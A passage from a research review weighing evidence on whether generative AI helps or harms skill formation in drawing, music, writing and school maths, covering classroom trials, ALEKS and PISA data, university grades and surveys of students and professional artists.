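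Sameness is a problem for skill formation if it lasts after people stop using AI, and the evidence on whether it lasts conflicts. *When ChatGPT is gone* reports that it did. Kumar and colleagues found that it lasted among people who had seen strategies but not among people who had seen ready-made ideas. This makes some sense, because people can apply a strategy to the next object. A strategy from a human teacher would presumably have the same effect, and art schools have long produced graduates with a recognisable house style. Contractor and Reyes found no sign of sameness in the essays their students wrote unaided a week later, though those essays were factual, not fiction.

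Better models may not fix the problem. In *IDEAFix* (2026), models from different companies gave similar ideas, many of them about digital technology, even when prompted to be original. But *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier work had studied models at a single point in time, so it was unclear whether their ideas would become less similar.

AI's creative work has improved. Holzner and colleagues found that people beat AI at creative writing by 0.72 SD, but their literature search ended in May 2025. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes compete with AI at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version 83% of the time when the AI worked from a prompt. After the researchers trained the AI further on each author's complete works, the judges preferred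 the AI version 62% of the time. Some experts were shaken to learn what they had preferred and doubted their own taste. If young writers react the same way, they may practise less, but the researchers did not track anyone's writing afterwards.

### Whether artistic training helps people use AI

One argument for learning to draw even though AI can make pictures is that training also makes people better at using AI. Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 50 professional visual artists, who averaged 22 years of experience, and 49 laypeople with similar levels of education and English.

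Everyone wrote prompts of up to 30 words for an image generator. In one task, they tried to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. In the other, each prompt had to begin with set wording, for instance specifying a particular car, and they tried to make an image as different as possible from the original. A program then measured how similar each image was to the original.

The artists did better at both tasks, and their images in the second task were also more varied as a group. Their advantage was small, but it held after the researchers allowed for the artists' greater experience with AI. On a scale where 1 means identical, laypeople's copies scored 0.03 lower than artists'. Being an artist explained about 3% of the variation in the copying task and 1% in the other.

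The artists' advantage is a weaker argument for drawing lessons than it might seem. The study didn't assign people to become artists, so those with a good eye may have chosen art in the first place. It also excluded art students, so the results don't show how much training it takes to get the advantage. GPT-4o, given the same tasks, wrote prompts that did as well as the artists' at copying and better on average at producing something different, although the best images came from people. If a chatbot can write prompts, skill at writing them may not stay valuable for long.

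Older research that Eisenmann and colleagues cite provides better evidence. In a 2001 study, art students did better than other students at copying pictures by hand and at visual tasks that required no drawing. If learning to draw is part of the reason, it improves visual skills as well as drawing ability, and students would use those visual skills to judge AI-generated images.

Beginners in music seem to lack something similar. In *MusicScaffold* (2025), teenagers used the music generators Suno and Udio in class. When asked to express excitement mixed with nervousness, most typed something like "a bit excited and scared" instead of asking for a dotted rhythm or a shift to a minor key. Their pieces used only 1.2 musical dimensions on average, and 83% said they wanted the music to be richer but did not know what else to change, which is something a music course teaches.

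*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) describes a similar limit in a study of 40 children aged 7 to 12, who made stories both with an AI system and with an ordinary storyboard. The AI stories were richer and more creative, but how well a story held together still depended on the child's storytelling ability without AI. Structure is harder to learn, and it may be a better sign of a child's skill than the richness of an AI-assisted story.

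### Classes in drawing, music and design

No 2025 or 2026 trial in drawing, music, design or creative writing classes seems to have ended by testing what students could make without AI. Several came close but measured something else.

The longest experiment was a 13-week composition course for 405 music majors in China. Zhuang and Li (2026) report it as a clear success in *The influence of collaborative music creation supported by generative artificial intelligence*. Some classes used AI to help write lyrics and music, and others did not. Students then filled in questionnaires with statements such as "I consider myself a creative person". Instructors reviewed the finished compositions, but the paper compares only the questionnaire results.

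The AI group scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher on a five-point scale, or roughly 3 to 5 SD. Teaching almost never has effects that large, and the harm in the Turkish maths trial was only about 0.2 SD. It is more likely that the groups differed from the start, or that students knew which answers the researchers hoped for, than that AI transformed their musical ability.

Shen, Lee and He (2026), in *Generative AI in creative education*, show why such questionnaires are poor evidence. They linked questionnaires from 133 animation and illustration undergraduates to the students' earlier and final project marks. Students who used AI reported gaining more transferable skill than similar students who didn't, but their final marks were no better. Across the whole sample, the skill students reported was almost uncorrelated with their marks.

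AI users also scored about 1 to 1.3 points lower out of 20 for authorship, meaning visible evidence of the student's own decisions. The markers didn't know who had used AI. But students chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed already, and the authorship marks don't measure how well a student could draw without AI.

In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, Wei and Li (2026) randomly assigned 120 art and design students to use a chatbot or an image generator for ideas, and then one or the other to develop the work. The task was to reconstruct the colours of a Tang-dynasty ceramic camel. Students came up with better ideas with the chatbot than with the image generator, but no sequence of tools produced clearly better final pieces. Students who used the chatbot first and the image generator second scored higher on a knowledge test straight afterwards. The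 study had no group without AI, and the researchers say that their results don't establish durable learning.

Two studies included observational or unaided drawing, which is the right kind of task:

- In *Toward sustainable aesthetic education*, arts and crafts students took a two-week landscape-sketching workshop and then drew scenery from observation. One group could use AI and the other couldn't. The researchers measured changes in students' disposition to think critically, not how well they drew.
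- In *AIfred* (2026), 36 people made one drawing without help, one with ChatGPT's help and one with help from a desk robot. Three art and design professors ranked each person's drawings. The robot-assisted drawing came first for 33 people and the unaided one came last for 31.

The robot result shows impressive performance with assistance. If the unaided drawing came first, some of the improvement may also come from practice. Another unaided drawing a week later would have tested learning with very little extra work.

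Research on feedback tools for artists has the same gap. Most of the digital artists who tried the tool in *Artly* (2026) thought it helped them learn without overriding their style, but according to the paper, further work is needed to find out whether such tools improve skill. The architecture students in *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026) rated their own creative skills after using AI, and one reported being able to compare five or six room layouts instead of two or three. That could be good practice in choosing between designs, but a questionnaire can't show whether it is.

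Children are even less studied. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on possible harms from digital technology, but only 21 were about AI. Almost all of those covered adults and university students, and most relied on self-reports. *The impact of AI-based painting technology on children's creative thinking* cites studies in which children chose more varied themes and had more original ideas with AI painting tools than on paper. These studies, too, measured what children did while using the tools.

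### The trial that would settle it

A good trial would follow beginners through at least a school year of a drawing course. Researchers would randomly assign them to draw without AI, to get AI feedback on drawings they make themselves, or to use an image generator however they like. Everyone would draw from life, under supervision and without help, at the start, at the end and six months later. Teachers who didn't know which group each student was in would judge the drawings for accuracy and originality, and researchers would compare how varied each group's work was.

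The researchers would also need to record how much each student drew. The chess players who could ask for help played fewer training games, and students who generate pictures may draw less. The researchers should also count how many students in each group give up drawing, because a difference between the groups could distort the comparison, as in the first fractions experiment.

The trial would need about 400 students per group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD reliably. If the first drawings predict the last ones well, with a correlation of about 0.7, it would need about 200 per group, or 600 students in all. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise these numbers. Six hundred students is more than any of the art and music studies above had, but fewer than in the Turkish maths trial or the one in Sierra Leone.

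The same design would work for composition or short stories, with students writing in a supervised room. The hardest part would be keeping the no-AI group from using AI at home for a year, since Shen and Tamkin had trouble preventing its use even for about an hour.

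## Test scores and course records since ChatGPT

Researchers running a trial choose the chatbot, the exercise and the time limit, whereas students doing homework choose these themselves, usually with nobody watching. To study what happens outside trials, some researchers use existing records, such as exam results, course grades and logs of how long students spend on each maths problem.

Test scores and course records cover far more students than any trial and go back years, but nobody assigned AI use at random. OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at the same time, in November 2022, so no group of schools got it later than the others. Students were also still catching up after the pandemic, which would have changed their scores even without chatbots. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers have to compare against something that ChatGPT affected less.

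### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compare word problems with graph problems in the logs of ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year, from fifth grade to college. A student can paste a word problem about speeds or mixtures into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, because the problem is all text. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

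The researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. From early 2023, students spent less and less time on word problems, while time on graph problems stayed about the same. By summer 2025, time on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, older students went from about four minutes per word problem to less than three.

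The fall probably comes from a minority of problems that students finish in seconds. If copying an answer takes 20 seconds and solving the problem takes four minutes, college students would need to copy only about one word problem in eight to produce it. (The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight.)

ALEKS also runs a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which maths course a new student starts in. Some students take it under supervision and others alone. They typically take it once, practise on the platform and then retake it. The researchers used the retake to measure learning, counting only the one question in 30 that the software picks without regard to the student's earlier answers. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

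| Placement test | Time spent on word problems | Odds of getting a word problem right on the retake |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 12% lower | 85% higher |
| Supervised | No change | 25% lower |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A student who gets 80% of word problems right has odds of 4 to 1. If her odds fall by 25%, they become 3 to 1, and she gets 75% right. FutureEd describes the change as a fall from 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%. The estimated loss is about 0.16 SD by a standard conversion, close to the 0.2 SD that Turkish pupils lost with an unrestricted chatbot.

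### From the comparison to the cause

The change in time appeared only on problems that students can paste into a chatbot, only when nobody was watching, and mostly among students old enough to work alone. This pattern is hard to explain unless students were using chatbots to get answers. Weaker maths skills or setbacks from the pandemic would probably have changed times on both kinds of problem, with or without a supervisor. ALEKS added no AI tutoring of its own during the period.

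The evidence that students learned less because they rushed is weaker. It rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the fall in the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The practice logs and the placement tests come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed were the ones who later did badly.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. But the rise without supervision shows only that some students use AI during the test. The fall under supervision could have a separate cause, most obviously weaker reading, since word problems involve more reading than graph problems and teenagers' reading has got worse in many countries. Supervised students' results on the two kinds of problem were not diverging before ChatGPT, which counts against this explanation.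 However, those records begin in 2020, so they cover only about two years before ChatGPT.

The fall in scores also looks large for the amount of copying. If one college student in eight copied every word problem and the rest copied none, the copiers would have to score about 40 points lower on the test to pull the average down from 80% to 75%. Students may copy more than that when they practise for a placement test, but AI may also have caused only part of the fall.

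Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS. The company may have an interest in blaming outside chatbots for poor results, but the finding also reflects badly on its own product, since it means ALEKS may credit students with skills they don't have.

The Chinese homework study that Contractor and Reyes cite, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), also links rushed work to worse exam results.

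### The summer dip

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026), a study of ordinary high school tests, is much more reassuring. It uses the school holidays to estimate where students rely on ChatGPT most. Students have little homework in summer, so if an area's ChatGPT traffic drops sharply when school ends, much of its normal traffic is probably schoolwork.

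The study measured ChatGPT traffic mainly by Google searches for "chatgpt", which closely matched visits to the site in the 15 states with both figures. In 2023 and 2024, use was more than 50% higher during term than in summer. The study then compared this term-time rise with the share of high school pupils who met the standard on 75 state and national tests, after allowing for each state's usual results and for nationwide changes in a given year.

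Areas with a lot of school ChatGPT use may differ in other ways. They might be richer, for instance, and richer areas might have recovered faster from the pandemic. Third graders provide a check because they live in the same areas and went through the same pandemic, but few of them would have used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 or 2024. If their scores were linked to the term-time rise, something other than AI would have to be responsible. The author found almost no link for grades 3 to 8.

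There was almost no difference for high school pupils either. Where the term-time rise was 10 percentage points larger, the share of pupils who met the standard was 0.03 to 0.13 points higher, depending on the subject, and none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Some results became significant after allowing for local education levels, ethnicity and the number of college students, but they look like noise, since ninth graders did better in English where ChatGPT use was higher and eleventh graders did worse. Results for the SAT and ACT, the US college entrance exams, were slightly negative, but they are weak evidence because they cover only two years of state averages.

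### What the averages could hide

This method's biggest weakness is that it compares areas with each other in the same year, so it would find no effect if ChatGPT harmed pupils equally everywhere.

The study would also have difficulty detecting harm to a minority of pupils. Suppose 10% of pupils in one area copy their homework, nobody does in another, and each copier loses 0.2 SD. The first area's average would fall by only 0.02 SD, and the share of pupils who meet the standard would fall by less than one percentage point. The study could easily miss a fall that small, because in maths it cannot rule out a loss of about 0.7 points between two areas whose term-time rise differs by a typical amount.

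Gains for some pupils and losses for others might also cancel out. The author checked for this using the share of pupils at the top and bottom levels of each test, and found only small effects at both ends. This check would show whether AI helped strong pupils and hurt weak ones, but not whether it helped pupils who ask for explanations and hurt those who copy its answers, if both kinds exist at every level.

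The data are also getting old. The 2024 tests took place within about two years of ChatGPT's release, when pupils who copied its maths answers often got them wrong, as the Turkish trial showed in late 2023. According to the trend in the ALEKS logs, the drop in the time high school students spent on word problems grew from about 18% by spring 2024 to 31% by summer 2025. Use of AI for homework rose further that autumn, and pupils now in their last year of high school have had ChatGPT since eighth grade.

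More recent data would not solve this, because the summer dip vanished in 2025. The author attributes this to growth in personal use, which made schoolwork a small part of ChatGPT's traffic. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of messages about work, including schoolwork, fell from 47% to 27%. The ALEKS comparison may also be becoming less reliable, as Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge, because chatbots can now read graphs and some can operate a web browser.

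### University grades

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd's *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* uses the records of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university to compare courses that mostly grade take-home work with courses that mostly grade supervised exams. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the take-home courses rose by about 1 point out of 100 on average, and by about 2.5 points among students near the bottom.

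Students could use AI for the take-home work, so the higher grades measure assisted performance. Hausman and colleagues looked at later courses to see whether students had learned more, and found that those who did better in AI-compatible courses did not later do better in courses where AI was of little use. This suggests that the higher grades came from the AI. It doesn't show that students learned less than they would have without it, though Hausman and colleagues mention "possible losses in traditional human capital", meaning ordinary skills and knowledge, in their abstract.

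University of Michigan researchers describe a weakness in this result in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*. A course could count as take-home one year and exam-based the next, and when Hausman and colleagues kept only courses that stayed in the same group, the rise was no longer statistically significant.

The Michigan researchers ran a similar comparison on 138,386 students at a large US university between 2016 and 2025. They found no clear rise in grades and could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B. Most of their estimates are not distinguishable from the Israeli ones or from those of a study at a public university in Texas, which also found that grades rose in take-home courses. The three teams disagree mainly about whether such a small rise matters.

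The rise may be small partly because teachers reacted. Many courses had moved to take-home work during the pandemic and have since been moving back to supervised exams. The researchers also found that students with high test scores before college still got better grades in take-home courses, and that this link was about as strong as before ChatGPT. It should have weakened if weak students were using AI to overtake strong ones, but it would remain if students of all abilities used AI about equally.

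### Students whom a detector flagged

All of these studies infer AI use from something else. In *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024), Wecks and colleagues tried to identify the users in an accounting class directly by running AI-detection software on students' work. They compared the exam scores of flagged students with those of the rest and found a strong negative effect of AI use, according to *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*.

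This comparison is weak evidence that using AI lowered students' exam results. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human writing, which blurs the difference between the two groups. They also check only what students hand in, so a student who used ChatGPT to explain depreciation and then wrote her own answer would count as a non-user. The flagged group is therefore mostly careless copiers, who may have done poorly on the exam anyway. Adjusting for students' other characteristics helps only if the researchers measured the ones that matter, and motivation is hard to measure.

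The same problem can arise even when researchers know exactly who used the chatbot. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), which used logs from a proof-writing course, students who used the chatbot more between the second and third midterms tended to do worse on the third. But among students with the same score on the second midterm, the less confident ones used it more. Their lack of confidence may have been justified, in which case they would have done worse with or without the chatbot.

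### Do the results conflict?

The results of the ALEKS study and the summer-dip study are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. On the ALEKS trend, the odds of getting a word problem right would have fallen by about 14% by spring 2024, so a student who used to get 80% of word problems right would get about 77%. If a third of a maths test is word problems and the rest is unaffected, her total score would drop by less than one percentage point. The difference between areas with heavy and light ChatGPT use would be even smaller.

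The ALEKS data cover only one kind of maths problem, so they don't show a loss across everything students learn. A loss that broad would be large enough to show up in ordinary test results, and the two studies would then conflict.

The summer-dip study offers other explanations for the null result. Students may skip less work than people think, or make up for it by studying before an important test. But the ALEKS placement test is also important, and students did worse on it. Or the skipped work may never have taught them much, which would mean that some homework was a waste of time before AI existed.

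### International test results

The largest new set of scores comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In September 2026, the OECD (2026) published the 2025 results, which cover 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Average maths and reading scores in OECD countries were the lowest on record. Reading scores had fallen by 28 points since 2015, and *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low* reports that 14 of those points were lost between 2022 and 2025, the largest drop between two rounds. Science scores, which had been falling since 2009, held steady after 2022.

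Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists excessive use of AI among the causes, along with shorter attention spans and too few teachers. Half of the fall in reading came before students had ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it. As a rough estimate, AI could explain 4 points of the rest if the students who use it for schoolwork almost every day, about one in five, had each lost 0.2 SD, as in the Turkish trial. (PISA scores have an SD of roughly 100 points.) It could explain 9 points if the same loss applied to the 46% of students who use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, a figure from the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The effect could be larger still, because years of use could do more damage than the trial's four lessons.

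PISA also asked students how they use AI. Those who never or almost never have it draft their writing assignments scored 509 in science, and those who have it do this almost every day scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The 28-point difference is about a third of the 85-point gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students. The OECD doesn't claim that AI lowered scores, and its chapter *Student school life and beyond* warns that the pattern may reflect who uses AI and how. Hong (2026) nevertheless writes in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that PISA found AI had led to lower scores.

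The details support that warning. Students who have AI summarise their reading between once a month and twice a week score higher than those who do so twice a year or less. If AI lowered scores, students who hardly use it should score almost as well as those who never use it. Their low scores suggest that the groups differ in some other way.

Family income doesn't explain the gap, because the students who avoid AI tend to come from poorer homes. They report asking for help more often than occasional users do, which might partly explain why they do better. When students use AI "to help me learn" instead of for a particular task, weekly users do about as well as non-users of similar background, while daily and occasional users do worse.

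Other PISA findings fit the idea that AI does some harm. Students reported spending 11% less time on homework than in 2022, possibly because some get quick answers from AI, although teachers may also set less. The science gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed, mainly because advantaged students, who use AI more, did worse. But comparisons between countries don't show this link. High-scoring countries include Korea and Singapore, where students use AI a lot, and Japan and Estonia, where they use it less.

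The OECD says in a press release that frequent AI users do better if their school teaches them to judge AI output. But schools that teach this have more advantaged students, and after adjusting for background, the OECD found no average link between these lessons and science scores.

### Records of artistic skill

None of these records measures drawing, music or fiction. PISA's questions about leisure come closest. Between 2022 and 2025, 15-year-olds cut back on creative activities such as making digital content and spent more time on social networks. This may mean that young digital artists are practising less, but the OECD didn't link the change to AI, and the questions don't cover drawing on paper.

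Exam boards could probably produce better evidence from marks they already hold. A board that marks both a portfolio students build over months and a piece they make under supervision could repeat the ALEKS comparison for art. If portfolio marks had risen since 2022 while supervised marks had fallen, AI would be a likely reason, and the board would know roughly how much drawing skill its students had lost.

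## What students, young artists and their teachers report

Researchers have to ask students why they handed an exercise to AI and whether they wanted to, because exam marks and maths logs don't record this. Almost all research on young artists also relies on asking people. Students can describe their reasons for using AI, the pressure they feel, and the point in a drawing or an essay where they turn to it. They are much less reliable on whether their skill has fallen, because they would have to know how well they would have done without AI. For example, some Swiss pupils linked AI to reduced thinking in their essays, but nobody tested whether they were right.

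### What beginners want help with

For *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, researchers interviewed 13 American beginners who make art mainly for enjoyment. They built six AI prototypes based on the problems the beginners described, then discussed the prototypes in four workshops with 13 people, including some of the interviewees. (The paper's introduction gives the numbers as 15 interviewees and 14 workshop participants.) Only three interviewees listed an AI tool they had used, so most were describing help they would like to have.

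They wanted to find reference images faster, see how several references would look in one picture, get feedback from someone with a trained eye, and learn new techniques. Some of this would save time without reducing practice. For example, a beginner learns little about drawing a falling figure from spending an hour on Pinterest looking for a photo of one.

Other requests would take away part of the exercise. One painter avoids busy scenes because choosing what to paint takes too long, and wanted a tool that reduces a photo to its essentials. But deciding what to leave out is a large part of what a landscape painter learns. Another artist wished something had caught an arm in the wrong perspective before the colouring and shading. A good teacher would point that out too, so this help does no harm if the artist then redraws the arm.

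The beginners were often good critics of the prototypes. One prototype turned a finished picture into a video of how someone might have made it. Several beginners thought the video looked like tracing, because parts of the picture appeared one after another. They wanted to see the order in which a person draws, starting with the gesture and basic forms and adding detail last. Some also worried that AI references with bad anatomy would teach them the wrong thing.

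Interviewees also feared for their own style and authorship. One had imagined a character with a rounder face than the one in an AI image, and regretted not working out the character before seeing the AI's version. Others would not upload their drawings in case the AI copied them, or would not use it unless the artists whose work trained it had agreed and been paid. These last two objections would remain even if AI were shown not to harm learning.

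### An art course in a primary school

*Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* covers 132 pupils and two art teachers in China over eight lessons. The pupils worked in groups on projects such as a model of a dragon from a Chinese legend, and could use an image generator and a chatbot for help. One group did not know how to design the dragon's eyes until they saw a generated image of a dragon with blue eyes.

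One teacher said AI images gave a starting point to pupils who draw badly or struggle to think of ideas, and let them express themselves more freely. The teachers also worried that pupils would learn less if AI could do the whole project, such as reproducing an object. The teacher who let weak drawers copy AI images to practise basic skills would not accept copying from pupils who already draw well, because she expected them to come up with something of their own. Her approach is more careful than a ban, but she would have to apply different rules to children in the same class.

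In the last phase, sixteen groups of sixth graders designed posters of a future city, six with AI and ten without. Pupils with AI rated their satisfaction with the lesson at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the others. They did not feel that they had expressed more creativity (5.3 with AI and 5.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance). The researchers did not test what the pupils could draw afterwards. The extra satisfaction may come from novelty, since the other groups had no computer.

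### Art students and their tutors

In *Art or Algorithm?*, Arts SU's report on its focus groups at University of the Arts London, students disagree about which part of the work they need to do themselves. A tailoring student said tutors encouraged the class to develop concepts by generating quick images and repeatedly adjusting them. A fine art student called having ideas "the most fun bit" and said work feels hollow if it isn't personal. Both could be right about their own courses. The tailoring student still has to cut and sew the jacket, but the fine art student is training to have ideas, so the start of a project is the worst time for her to use AI. Arts SU nevertheless recommends encouraging students, where necessary, to restrict AI to ideation, research and repetitive tasks.

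Students described mixed signals from their tutors about AI. A fashion marketing student said most tutors had called AI lazy, but in the second year one allowed it for some tasks. An animation student said people didn't know when they had to cite it. Fine art students suspected tutors were making slides with AI, and one compared the result to two AIs talking to each other. A journalism student asked ChatGPT to break down her tutors' feedback, a use most teachers would probably welcome.

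Art schools elsewhere are having similar arguments. In *Art schools are being torn apart by AI*, published in The Verge, Weatherbed (2026) describes growing dread about the prospects of her brother, who studies 3D modelling and animation. She reports that colleges are teaching students to use AI even though some students and staff hate it. AIChief's summary of her report lists Massachusetts College of Art and Design, California Institute of the Arts and London's Royal College of Art among the colleges that encourage students to explore AI.

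Inside Higher Ed reports that a professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, required animation students to use AI, and that a heated debate took place in a hallway of the fine arts building. The University of Central Florida says its animation students have raised concerns about a new course called "The Art of AI". Ocean State Media's *‘Slop’ or innovation?* describes students and professors at the Rhode Island School of Design as divided. In the most extreme case, Tangermann's *Furious Protestor Tears AI-Generated Art Off Wall of Exhibit* reports that police at the University of Alaska Fairbanks detained a student for ripping AI art off a wall and eating it, reportedly in protest. Reporters tend to cover disputes, so these cases show that some art students object strongly but not how many do.

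Teachers also disagree, partly because they see different problems. Heather Schatz, who teaches an introductory art course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined more than 600 student papers. She concluded from vague phrases such as "colorful palette" that students were using AI, according to The Daily Cardinal's *AI stirs debate in UW art classrooms* (2025). She may well be right, but beginners who haven't yet learned to look closely at a painting also write vague phrases such as "dark and gloomy". Either way, the students haven't practised describing what they see.

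Giovanni Aloi, who teaches art history at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, responded to AI by having students present and discuss their work aloud every week, the student paper F Newsmagazine reports. At York College of Pennsylvania, Ry Fryar teaches students to direct AI tools at a professional level. He told Observer (2025) that without creativity the results are "common, therefore dull and fundamentally inexpert".

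For *Generative AI in the Applied Arts* (2025), Andreou, Pereira and colleagues interviewed ten professionals who work with AI. One, a graphic design lecturer, tries to make students learn traditional procedures before they use AI. Another, an exhibition designer, complained that art schools still concentrate on oil painting and asked, "where is the AI course?" A college could satisfy both by teaching drawing first and AI later, though students who worry about finding work may not want to wait. That order also fits the point about calculators, that they do least harm to people who already have the skill.

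### The pressure to use AI

That worry is understandable given what professionals say. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 artists, most of them in the United States, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. Yet 80% believed they were competing with it, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

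About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, and about a third said theirs discouraged it. Most of the encouragement was in formal jobs. One artist's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Another said AI was encouraged so strongly that it felt mandatory. A third of respondents had less time to finish each task than before.

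The artists whose clients or bosses discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or others who deal directly with clients. A scientific illustrator said art directors blacklist anyone they catch using it. Some illustrators choose clients who want human work, and many conventions ban AI art from their stalls.

So artists can refuse to use AI, but refusing is probably easier for those who are already established. An illustrator with loyal clients can turn down a job that requires AI. A student who wants a first job at a game studio can't be so selective, and if she expects every studio to ask for AI, she may feel that she has to use it at college too. This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues surveyed professionals, not students. Their closest evidence comes from an illustrator who found it demoralising to see younger artists give up because they saw no future in art.

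Applications to New York City's art schools have surged, however, according to a Gothamist article cited by Pratt Institute, an art college in the city. The article attributes the surge to young people who want creative, hands-on careers in a world full of AI. AI may be leading some teenagers to give up on art and others to choose it.

The survey's percentages probably overstate artists' opposition to AI. Jiang and colleagues recruited most respondents through the first author's social network and told them the survey was about AI's effects on their work, so artists who were angry about AI had more reason to answer. Andreou and colleagues selected people who use AI. Neither sample shows what share of artists refuse AI.

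Artists' refusal to use AI can weaken over time, as Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*. They followed a group of Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, interviewing and surveying them every year. The group began with 17 painters aged 19 to 34, and 13 stayed to the end. The painters rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how positive they felt about using AI in creative work.

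| Year | Average rating | What painters said |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.2 | AI was a toy |
| 2022 | 1.2 | AI images were "garbage" and threatened their work |
| 2023 | 5.1 | The images had improved and made useful references |
| 2024 | 8.1 | Commercial work left them little choice |
| 2025 | 7.6 | AI was routine, but they worried about pay and sameness |

In 2022, one painter felt out of touch if he ignored the AI drafts that colleagues posted in a group chat. Two years later he said he still disliked AI art but had no choice because his colleagues used it. Another painter used to make one game concept drawing a week and now makes three a day with AI, for almost the same salary.

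AI also changed which parts of the work the painters practised. One professional no longer draws the rough sketch he shows to clients, because AI produces it. A hobbyist draws the sketch by hand, has AI colour it, and then corrects the result. These painters had been drawing for about seven years on average when the study began. A first-year student who copied either routine would skip practice that the painters had already done.

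Nobody tested whether the painters' drawing got better or worse. The paper also quotes 2025 remarks by a painter who, according to its own table, left the study after 2022. The broad trend doesn't depend on that quotation, but the discrepancy is a reason not to put much weight on any single quotation.

### What students believe about their own learning

Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students in China in summer 2026 and interviewed 18 of them. About 75% said that their growing skill with AI had improved their assignment grades, and 61% said it had improved their exam grades. Students can often use AI for assignments but not in exams, so this gap would be expected if much of the benefit came from AI's help with the work rather than from learning.

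Even so, most students thought their exam results had improved too. Fan and Liu didn't check the students' marks, and they named AI skill as the cause in their questions, which may have encouraged students to agree. Fan and Liu also cite a randomised experiment with 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved essays without any clear gain in knowledge.

Several of the experiments described earlier recorded both what learners believed and what a test or mark showed.

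| Learners | What they believed | What the results showed |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils with an unrestricted chatbot | They had learned as much as other pupils | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Turkish pupils with a chatbot that gave hints | They had done better in the exam | About the same scores |
| US undergraduates without AI | AI would have raised their later score by 25 points | A gain of about 4 points |
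| English pupils aged 14–15 | The chatbot helped more than taking notes | Better memory and understanding after taking notes |
| Animation and illustration undergraduates | AI users had gained more transferable skill | Final marks no better |

All of these errors favour AI, probably because learners judge by how easily the work went, as the rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment seem to have done.

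Learners aren't always wrong about how AI affects their learning, though. Some of the software developers and chess students seem to have noticed that it was getting in the way, and the US undergraduates who had used it guessed its effect almost correctly. But the Turkish pupils had also used AI and still misjudged its effect, so experience doesn't always correct the mistake.

Students can probably report which steps they skipped more reliably than how skipping them affected their marks. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees described skipping the intermediate reasoning, "so there is less of my own logical thinking". Two others linked deadlines to thinking less for themselves or relying more on AI. Another learned from step-by-step questions but also felt lazier, which suggests that dividing students into good and bad users is too simple. One student found it less embarrassing to ask AI than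 a teacher, a benefit that a strict ban would remove.

Students may also be too confident that they can catch AI's mistakes. Although 92% said they verify its output, only 74% thought they had become better at judging its accuracy. One student accepted a wrong answer about tax law and concluded that you have to know a subject to judge AI's answers about it. Another checked answers by seeing whether different chatbots gave the same one, which fails if they make the same mistake.

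In *Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI*, 71% of 112 young learners thought that making art with AI develops critical judgment, but only 36% thought it improves execution skills such as composition. The paper interprets this as a sign that the value of art education is moving from technique to concept. However, the results table says "executional skills" where the questionnaire in the appendix says "tool operation skills", so it is unclear what the 36% were agreeing to. Only about a third of the respondents were studying an arts subject.

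The 71% who said that choosing between AI images trains judgment may be right, but the survey didn't test whether their judgment had improved. The teenagers who used music generators in class also made many choices, and most still couldn't say what to change to make a piece richer. An art student can check her drawing skill more easily than a history student can check her understanding, because she can draw the same chair without AI every few months and compare the drawings.

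## Rules in schools, exam portfolios and art colleges

Schools, exam boards and art colleges have made rules about AI without waiting for better evidence. Some ban it, usually for students below a certain age. Some let students use it if they report it. Others require students to do certain parts of a task without it, or promise that nobody has to use it. Many institutions combine two or three of these approaches.

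### Bans and delays

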